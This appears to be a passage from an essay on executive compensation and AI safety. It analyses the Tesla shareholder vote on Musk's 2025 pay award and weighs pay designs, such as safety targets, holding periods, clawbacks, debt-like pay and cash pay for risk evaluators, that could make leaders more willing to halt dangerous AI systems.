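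Fortune (2025) reported that ISS had "unmitigated concerns" about the size and design of Musk's Tesla award. ISS pointed out that the board wanted Musk to keep his attention on Tesla but had not required him to. Electrek's *Major advisors urge Tesla investors to vote 'no'* adds that ISS thought the award would lock in extremely high pay for ten years and leave the board little room to adjust it.

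Glass Lewis objected mainly to dilution, the reduction in other shareholders' percentage ownership. It put the potential dilution at 11.3%, while the largest American companies typically grant about 1.1% of their shares each year to all employees combined. Tesla preliminarily valued the award at $87.8 billion, or $8.8 billion a year over ten years. The annual amount is nearly as much as the combined 2024 pay of 469 S&P 500 chief executives. Glass Lewis also thought the early milestones were too easy and that the award did too little to reduce Tesla's dependence on Musk.

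Several large public funds also opposed Tesla's proposed pay award for Elon Musk. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and owned 1.12% of Tesla, cited concerns about the award's size, dilution and dependence on one person, though it supported Tesla in the advisory vote on pay. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, objected that the award would concentrate power in a single shareholder, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Pension giants challenge Tesla's US$1 trillion Musk pay plan*. New York City's five pension funds also planned to vote against it, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proxy Advisers Rally Investors Against Musk Pay Package at Tesla*. In *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, DiNapoli (2025) called the award "pay for unchecked power" on behalf of New York State's fund.

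In *Steering Governance*, the State Board of Administration of Florida urged shareholders to approve Elon Musk's Tesla pay award, arguing that it would create long-term value. Charles Schwab, which held about 0.6% of Tesla, also supported the award, according to Mint's *Tesla shareholders approve Elon Musk’s $1 trillion pay package* (2025).

Tesla's three biggest outside shareholders, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, did not announce their votes beforehand, according to *Musk Wins 1 Trillion Pay Package* (2025). Together they owned about 17% of Tesla, or 570 million shares. The votes against the award totaled 565 million, including some from the public funds, so the three cannot all have voted their full holdings against it. InvestmentNews' *Vanguard switched from anti stance to help push Musk’s pay package* reports that Vanguard backed Musk's earlier award in 2024 because Tesla's returns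 had been so high, though it called the award "a substantial outlier".

Tesla campaigned for approval of Elon Musk's pay award with advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, X, Google and the streaming service Paramount+, according to *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (Ervine, 2025). On November 6, 2025, shareholders cast 1.89 billion votes for the award and 565 million against, or 77.0% in favour.

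### The result without Musk's own shares

Musk could vote on his own award. He could vote about 509 million shares, including the 96 million granted in August, which had voting rights before they vested.

Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas affected whether Elon Musk's own shares counted in votes on his pay. When shareholders voted again on his 2018 award in 2024, Tesla was still a Delaware company and wanted approval from disinterested shareholders to help defend the award in court, so it excluded the shares of Musk and his brother Kimbal from the count. About 72% of the remaining votes approved the award. Texas law does not require a shareholder vote on such an award if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith. After the move, only Nasdaq's rules required a vote, and they allow every shareholder to vote, including the person receiving the award.

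The table uses the vote counts that Tesla published. The last column removes 509 million votes from the board's side, assuming that Musk voted as the board recommended each time. Both columns leave out abstentions.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | In favour without Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2025 award | 77.0% | 71.0% |
| Share plan, including the reserve for Musk | 79.1% | 73.6% |
| Advisory say-on-pay | 78.7% | 73.1% |
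| Re-elect Ira Ehrenpreis, chair of the compensation committee | 65.0% | 55.8% |
| Ask shareholders before limiting who can file proposals | 49.4% | 62.4% |
| Study linking executive pay to sustainability | 8.9% | 11.2% |

The award would have passed without Musk's votes. Ervine cites a lower figure of 66.9% without insiders, but that calculation removes about 725 million votes. That total probably includes shares from Musk's 2018 options, which he could not vote because he had not exercised the options.

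Musk's votes still made the award much harder to defeat. Abstentions counted as votes against, so at that turnout, 63% of the other shareholders' votes would have had to be against the award or abstentions, and only 29% were. Jessica Strine, who runs a shareholder advisory firm, told Reuters that a majority that small without Musk's votes would warrant a review of the chief executive's pay at a typical company. She did not expect one at Tesla, according to Pakistan Today's version of the Reuters report.

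Musk's votes probably defeated a proposal that Tesla ask shareholders before using a Texas rule on who can file proposals. The rule lets companies exclude shareholder proposals unless the people filing them own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, whichever is less, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. The existing federal minimum is $2,000 of stock held for three years. Most other shareholders apparently supported the proposal.

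Shareholders who lost the vote on the award also had little chance of challenging it in court. Tesla requires an investor or group to own 3% of the company before suing on its behalf, a stake that DiNapoli valued at roughly $30 billion. Only Musk, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street owned enough to sue alone. A proposal to repeal the requirement won 25% of the vote.

### Objections about money and power, not AI safety

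None of these advisers or funds stated an objection based on AI safety, such as that the award could make Musk less willing to stop a dangerous robotaxi or robot. Glass Lewis warned that the product targets could create "perverse incentives" because Tesla might chase production numbers at the expense of profit. The closest thing to a safety objection was in Business Insider, which, Ervine notes, mentioned concerns about the award encouraging outsized risks in building autonomous vehicles.

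The funds may still care about safety. They judge pay by their published voting policies, which are mostly about shareholders' financial interests and rights, and an investor with private doubts about robotaxis could have cited dilution as the reason for voting no. But a board reading these objections would see reasons to grant fewer shares or demand more of Musk's time, and no request to protect him financially if he ordered a halt.

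Some of the objections would also apply to a halt adjustment. Glass Lewis said the clause letting directors excuse missed milestones after outside events gives them too much discretion, and a halt adjustment would likewise let an executive earn shares after missing a target. An adviser might accept an adjustment with a clear trigger and an outside evaluator, but would probably oppose one that left the decision to directors.

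The sustainability proposal in the table, which asked Tesla to assess whether it could include sustainability measures in executive pay, came closest of those on the ballot to linking pay with safety. Even Glass Lewis and Norway's fund opposed it. A proposal about AI risk might do better, since a serious accident could cost shareholders a lot of money, but its sponsors would have to make that case.

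### Do proxy advisers have too much influence?

Musk complained that the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis own no shares yet sway index funds, which hold large stakes on behalf of their clients. Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm ARK Invest, made a similar criticism (Fortune, 2025). Goodwin (2026), who advised the Tesla board committee that developed the award, argues in *Tesla’s vote wasn’t about pay* that advisers apply standard checklists to companies that don't fit them. Tesla pointed out that both advisers had opposed its pay proposals since 2018, while its market value rose twentyfold.

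Advisers can also make mistakes. Glass Lewis valued the first tranche "well in the $100 billion range", but the shares in that tranche would be worth only $18.8 billion at the price needed to earn them, even before the deduction. Larcker and colleagues found that share prices tended to fall slightly when boards changed pay to suit advisers, which suggests that investors did not always value the changes.

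Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013), in *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, found that advisers' recommendations were the main determinant of say-on-pay results. But investors paid more attention to some of the advisers' reasons than to others, so at least some investors were not following blindly. This partly supports the common argument that advisers only recommend and that the biggest investors do their own analysis.

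The Tesla vote weakens the critics' case against the larger proxy advisers. Goodwin presents it as proof that shareholders can judge for themselves, and Egan-Jones' *Missing the Mark* (2025) emphasizes that shareholders rejected the two larger advisers' recommendation by more than 50 percentage points. Egan-Jones is a smaller rival and had backed the award. If shareholders can reject the advice so decisively, the advisers do not control the result. However, Tesla had unusually loyal small investors and an expensive campaign, and a less famous company might find a negative recommendation much harder to overcome.

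### New limits on advisers and shareholder proposals

Goodwin notes that by January 2026 an executive order had directed regulators to scrutinize foreign-owned and "politically motivated" advisers. The Justice Department later withdrew a 1987 letter in which it told ISS that it did not plan to take antitrust action against the firm. The department cited "significant competition concerns" about the concentration of power among advisers, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. Glass Lewis had already announced in October 2025 that in 2027 it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations and instead help clients vote according to their own views.

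Custom advice could help an investor who cares about AI safety, because Glass Lewis could apply that client's policy to every company in which the client holds shares. However, replacing standard recommendations with custom advice would mean that many investors no longer see the same recommendation. A fund that has never thought about safety halts would be unlikely to ask for a policy on them.

Shareholders may also find it harder to put proposals to a vote. In September 2026 the SEC proposed letting state law and companies' own rules govern these proposals (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). A lawsuit could pause the change, according to Webb and Gambetta's *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (2026). Investor advocates fear that states would compete to attract companies by restricting shareholders, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State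 Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. In December, McRitchie published talking points for investors asking Congress to oppose the plan (*Lobby Day*, 2026). If Texas's limits replaced the federal rule, a small investor who wanted Tesla to report on AI safety and pay might need 500 times as much stock to file a proposal.

Shareholders of American companies filed fewer proposals in 2026, and support in say-on-pay votes rose, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season Quietly Rewired How Shareholder Power Works* (Duman, 2026). These market-wide trends do not show how shareholders voted at the companies that build AI.

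### Companies where outside votes cannot decide

Outside shareholders have enough votes to reject a pay award at Microsoft and Nvidia, but not at Meta, SpaceX or, usually, Anthropic, because the founders control the result.

Even an advisory vote reveals little about outside shareholders' views at a company like SpaceX unless someone excludes the founder's votes. Musk holds 82.4% of the votes. If everyone voted and 60% of the outside votes went against his pay, SpaceX would still report 89% support. If every outside vote went against it, support would be 82.4%, still above Glass Lewis's 80% threshold for concern.

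## Pay terms that would reward or protect safety decisions

When shareholders reject an award, the board still has to design a better one. Directors who want pay to encourage caution about AI have few examples to copy. Most companies don't tie executive pay to AI goals, and the existing goals mostly reward executives for using or selling more AI.

### AI goals in current pay plans

The pay consulting firm Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found that only 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in their executives' incentives (Haggerty, *AI in Incentive Plans*). By August, the firm had found 65 (Cockle and Haggerty, 2026, *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company’s Strategy*). Of those 65, 14% had an explicit AI metric, 57% made AI part of a broader goal, such as improving efficiency, and 29% considered it when judging an individual executive.

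Large companies have moved faster. Mercer, another consulting firm, studied 145 early filers in the S&P 500 and found that 14% had an AI metric in their annual bonus plans, but only 2% had one in their long-term plans. All the long-term metrics concerned sales of AI to customers.

Some AI goals reward executives for little more than completing projects. Halozyme, a biotechnology company, had a bonus goal of completing three AI initiatives, according to Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America*. Salesforce, a business software company, ties pay more directly to the use of its AI products. Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge* reports that half of its latest performance option award depends on recurring revenue from its AI agent and data products. The other half depends on "Agentic Work Units", a count of the tasks AI agents carry out on its platform. Salesforce's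 executives could lose pay under both measures if the company withdrew an unsafe agent.

A few plans reward some form of oversight. Haggerty mentions a company that judges an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks, and a financial firm with milestones for AI governance as well as deployment. These goals seem to concern how a company's own staff use AI, rather than whether to release a frontier model. For companies that build such models, Cockle and Haggerty suggest giving more weight to technical progress, platform performance or critical talent, but they do not suggest a safety measure. Neither Pearl Meyer nor Mercer describes a plan that pays an executive for delaying or stopping an unsafe system.

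### Safety targets at Microsoft and Boeing

The simplest remedy is to add a safety target to the annual bonus. Microsoft did this for cybersecurity in the year to June 2025. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), security made up 10% of Satya Nadella's target cash bonus of $7.5 million. The directors scored him at 140% of target on security, which earned him about $1.05 million. His target stock award that year was $50 million, and 35% of it depended on revenue growth in Azure and other cloud services, including AI services. At target, he would therefore receive $17.5 million for cloud growth, compared with $0.75 million for security.

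Weak video game sales can reduce his pay more than weak security can. His total pay for the following year fell by nearly $6 million, to $90.6 million, and *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) links the fall to lower Xbox revenue.

Boeing added safety and quality metrics to its annual incentive plan in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people. In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) blew out of a 737-9 in flight. The metrics did not prevent another serious failure, though nobody can know whether Boeing would have done worse without them.

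Under the plan in Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement*, financial results determine 80% of the annual score, and a scorecard for safety and execution determines the other 20%. Boeing developed some of the safety measures with the American aviation regulator. They include the hours workers spend redoing work on each aircraft, shortages of parts and employees' proficiency. At target, the scorecard was worth $0.6 million to the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, in 2025, compared with $17.5 million for his long-term awards.

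Even a small bonus can show staff what the board cares about. Boeing uses its score to set bonuses for more than 100,000 employees, some of whom will see a fault long before the chief executive does. Boeing's shareholders encouraged the board to keep linking pay to safety.

Boeing's executives lost much more through an ordinary financial target. Their performance shares from 2023 paid nothing because the company missed its three-year goal for free cash flow. A strike, losses on fixed-price contracts, and slower production after the door-plug accident all contributed. The directors made no adjustment, so the executives bore part of the cost of the accident. But an executive who had slowed production in 2023 to find the fault before anything went wrong would also have put the cash target at risk, so a target like this can penalize prevention too unless it is adjusted for halts.

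### Why safety is hard to measure

Growth is much easier to measure than safety, which affects how a board should reward each. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when some of a worker's tasks are easier to measure than others, strong rewards for the easily measured ones draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

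Suppose an executive divides time between growth, which the board can measure, and safety, which it cannot. An extra hour on growth is worth *G* to the company, an extra hour on safety is worth *S*, and each extra hour on growth displaces *k* hours of safety work. If the executive would do some safety work without a reward and does not mind financial risk, a simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's model gives the best reward for an hour of growth work as

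*G* − *k* × *S*.

Suppose an hour of growth work is worth $10,000 and an hour of safety work is worth $30,000. If an extra hour on growth displaces 12 minutes of safety work, the best reward for that hour is $4,000. If it displaces 20 minutes, the best reward is zero, and the company should pay a fixed salary. A board that ignores harm to outsiders will undervalue safety work and reward growth too strongly. The board also cannot weaken the reward a founder gets from shares he or she already owns.

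If a board also tied pay to safety, five years without a disaster would hardly help it tell a careful executive from a careless one. A company with a 2% risk of catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through five years unharmed. If a careful executive halved the annual risk, that chance would rise only to about 95%.

Directors can instead reward things they can count, such as safety tests completed or staff assigned to safety. Microsoft's directors credited Nadella with devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme, which is a measure of effort. Counting the wrong things can do harm. In 2010, an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. By the company's own measures of injury rates and potential severity, that was its safest year ever, and its executives received safety bonuses.

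*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined the use of environmental, social and governance goals in setting chief executives' pay at S&P 100 companies. In almost all cases, outsiders could not easily tell whether the goals gave executives a useful incentive or were just another way to pay them. A board could set a target that an executive was sure to meet, and shareholders might never know. AI safety goals would be at least as hard to check, because much of the evidence about a frontier model is secret.

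Boards can also drop such goals quickly. The share of S&P 500 companies using diversity measures in executive pay fell from 52% to 22% in a year (Kerber, 2025, *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics*). Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with AI metrics (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *AI as a Performance Metric*). An AI developer under pressure from rivals might likewise drop a safety target in the year it began to matter.

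Safety targets are more promising where accidents happen often enough to measure. Tesla could count robotaxis towards Elon Musk's milestone only while the fleet's crash rate stayed below a set limit. Exceeding the limit could then cost him a whole tranche, worth $7.0 billion or more, instead of a small bonus. He would have a reason to dispute which crashes counted, so someone else would need to keep the records.

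No such record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier models, so a board would have to rely on expert judgment. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Boeing already has a safety committee that advises on pay metrics. An AI safety committee could do the same if its members understood the tests and could see the results.

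### Longer holding periods

Companies could instead delay executives' payouts until more of a decision's consequences are known. Bhagat and Romano (2009), in *Reforming Executive Compensation*, proposed barring executives from selling their incentive shares or exercising their options until two to four years after they leave the company.

Boeing has adopted a milder version, in which a fifth of each executive officer's 2026 long-term award vests after three years and the executive must then hold those shares for two more years. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season*, notes that investors are paying more attention to the time horizon of incentives.

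In the earlier example, a halt cuts the share price by 10% and a disaster would cut it by 80%. An executive who can sell everything next month, before any disaster, loses money by halting, no matter how likely the disaster is. An executive who must hold the shares for five years gains from halting if the halt removes a more than 12.5% risk of disaster during those years. If the share price recovers half of the 10% drop before the executive can sell, the threshold falls to 6.25%.

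Research on vesting dates supports this proposal. Evidence from banks is less encouraging, because large shareholdings apparently did not make chief executives notice the 2008 crisis coming.

A holding period also does nothing to discourage harm that never affects the share price. It would change little for most founders because they already keep most of their shares.

### Clawback after serious harm

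A clawback lets a company recover pay after something goes wrong. American stock exchange rules require listed companies to recover excess incentive pay from executive officers after certain accounting corrections. Microsoft's policy also covers misconduct.

Boeing's policy lets the company recover incentive pay from an executive who compromised the safety of its products by breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or who negligently supervised someone who did. The violation must have had, or be reasonably likely to have, a material adverse effect on the company, its customers or the public. Including the public is unusual and useful, because harm to strangers can trigger the policy even if the share price barely moves.

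Suppose an executive in the same example owns $400 million of stock, so a halt costs $40 million and a disaster would cost $320 million. If the company would also take back $80 million after a disaster, the threshold falls from 12.5% to 10%. If the directors would enforce the clawback only half the time, the threshold is about 11%. For a founder with $222 billion of stock, an $80 million clawback leaves the threshold at 12.5%.

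Enforcement is the main weakness. Boeing's directors can choose whether to recover the pay, and they might be reluctant to act against a chief executive they had supported. The bank Wells Fargo canceled or recovered about $69 million of pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, but only after a public scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. Boeing's policy also applies only if someone has broken a rule. AI developers often write their own safety policies, so a leader could release a dangerous model without breaking any rules.

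A new employer can also make up for clawed-back pay. When Boeing hired Jesus Malave as chief financial officer in 2025, it gave him $7 million to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back. Nothing suggests he had done anything unsafe, but another company could offset a safety clawback in the same way.

Musk's awards are so large that a clawback could matter to him. If he had earned eight Tesla tranches and the company's market value were $5.5 trillion, they would be worth about $320 billion after the deduction. With his agreement, Tesla could change his contract so that he would forfeit any unvested shares if he ignored a warning that a product was likely to kill people and it did.

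### Pay in company debt

Shareholders get most of the gains when a risky decision succeeds. Lenders get only the fixed amount the company owes them, so they have more reason to worry about a collapse. Executives paid partly in company debt would share some of the lenders' caution.

Edmans and Liu (2011) developed this idea in *Inside Debt*, which compares debt with a bonus paid only if the company stays solvent. An executive loses the bonus in any bankruptcy, whether lenders recover most of their money or almost none. An executive who holds debt also has a reason to limit the damage once bankruptcy is unavoidable. Edmans and Liu did not want debt to replace shares, which give managers more reason to make the company grow.

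A hypothetical company that is worth $100 billion and owes lenders $20 billion can either halt a risky AI programme or continue it with a 10% chance of disaster.

| Outcome | Company's value | Shareholders' part | Lenders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halts | $90bn | $70bn | $20bn |
| It continues without a disaster | $120bn | $100bn | $20bn |
| It continues and a disaster follows | $10bn | $0 | $10bn |

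On average, continuing leaves shareholders with $90 billion and lenders with $19 billion. Compared with halting, shareholders gain $20 billion and lenders lose $1 billion. A hired executive with 0.01% of the shares gains $2 million by continuing. To cancel that gain, the executive would need to hold 0.2% of the debt, which is $40 million. A founder with a fifth of the shares gains $4 billion and would need to hold four times as much debt as the company has to cancel that gain.

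*Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2015) proposed linking bank executives' pay to the price of insurance against the bank's default. This price rises when investors think default is more likely, so an executive who took on too much risk would lose pay before any collapse. The paper also found evidence that investors expect debt-like pay to make banks safer. However, shareholders might not want such contracts, because they can profit from the risk. Deposit insurance protects depositors, who then have little reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank.

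Debt-like pay suits banks better than most large AI developers. Microsoft and Alphabet are so far from default that a dangerous model could do enormous harm without threatening their lenders, so the price of their debt would barely change in response to a small chance of catastrophe. Debt-like pay is more relevant to companies that borrow heavily to build data centres, but their lenders might fear that a halt would make the loans harder to repay. In that case, debt-like pay would give executives another reason to continue development.

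### Cash for people who judge risk

A chief executive usually relies on others to assess a model's risks. The 2024 forum proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash would remove their financial interest in what they conclude. If a halt cut the share price by 5% to 20%, an evaluator with $1.5 million of company stock, about the average annual stock pay at OpenAI, would lose $75,000 to $300,000. An evaluator with no stock would avoid that loss, although a long halt might still threaten their job.

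Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports separating these roles. A company can tie pay closely to performance for people whose work it can measure, and pay the others a fixed salary. Similarly, in 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, called for banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the businesses those staff oversee.

The biggest developers could easily afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of stock. Replacing $1.5 million of stock a year for each of 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year. The evaluators would also need to sell the shares they already owned, or those shares would still influence their decisions.

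A better objection is that equity can make a warning more credible. If evaluators recommend a halt that will cost them a lot of money, colleagues may take them more seriously. Colleagues may also more readily trust staff who are paid the same way they are. This credibility matters more when leaders decide case by case whom to believe than when the company has agreed in advance which test results require a halt. Even without such an agreement, equity seems to do more harm than good, because it discourages evaluators from giving the warning at all.

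A company could instead pay evaluators a large prize if events proved them right. But people who need a regular income could not take the job, and a successful halt often prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary.

Even if evaluators are paid in cash, senior executives would still own shares and make the final decision. The evaluators therefore need a way to reach independent directors, and protection from being fired by the people whose products they assess.

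### A $3 million bonus and a large shareholding

Suppose a board offers each leader a $3 million bonus for making a justified safety halt. *Insider Selling* (Williams, 2026) reports that Nadella directly owned 486,763 Microsoft shares after a sale on September 1 at an average price of $501.46. At that price, his remaining shares were worth about $244 million. The earlier estimate of $400 million also counted performance shares he had not yet earned. The table uses the earlier holdings for the other leaders and, for Musk, counts only his SpaceX shares.

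| Leader | Shares owned | Loss from a 5% fall | Loss from a 20% fall | Fall that $3m would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | $244m | $12m | $49m | 1.2% |
| Dario Amodei | $21bn | $1.1bn | $4.2bn | 0.014% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $222bn | $11bn | $44bn | 0.0014% |
| Elon Musk | $658bn | $33bn | $132bn | 0.0005% |

For Nadella, the bonus would roughly cover his loss from the estimated 1.1% fall in share price after a six-week delay, but no more than a quarter of his loss from a six-month halt. Zuckerberg would need an $11 billion bonus to fully cover even a 5% fall, and shareholders would reasonably question paying it.

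Cash pay suits safety evaluators. Bonuses, holding periods, clawbacks and debt could influence salaried executives such as Nadella and Sundar Pichai. Pay terms could also influence Musk, unlike other founders, because Tesla could attach safety conditions to awards worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Zuckerberg, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have no comparable awards, so the only way to greatly reduce what a halt would cost them is to shrink their shareholdings, for example through irrevocable gifts.

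Boards can still change the pay of the people who advise a founder. Meta could add safety conditions to its six executives' options and pay its evaluators in cash. Zuckerberg might then hear about a danger sooner, but he would still have $222 billion at stake when he decided what to do.
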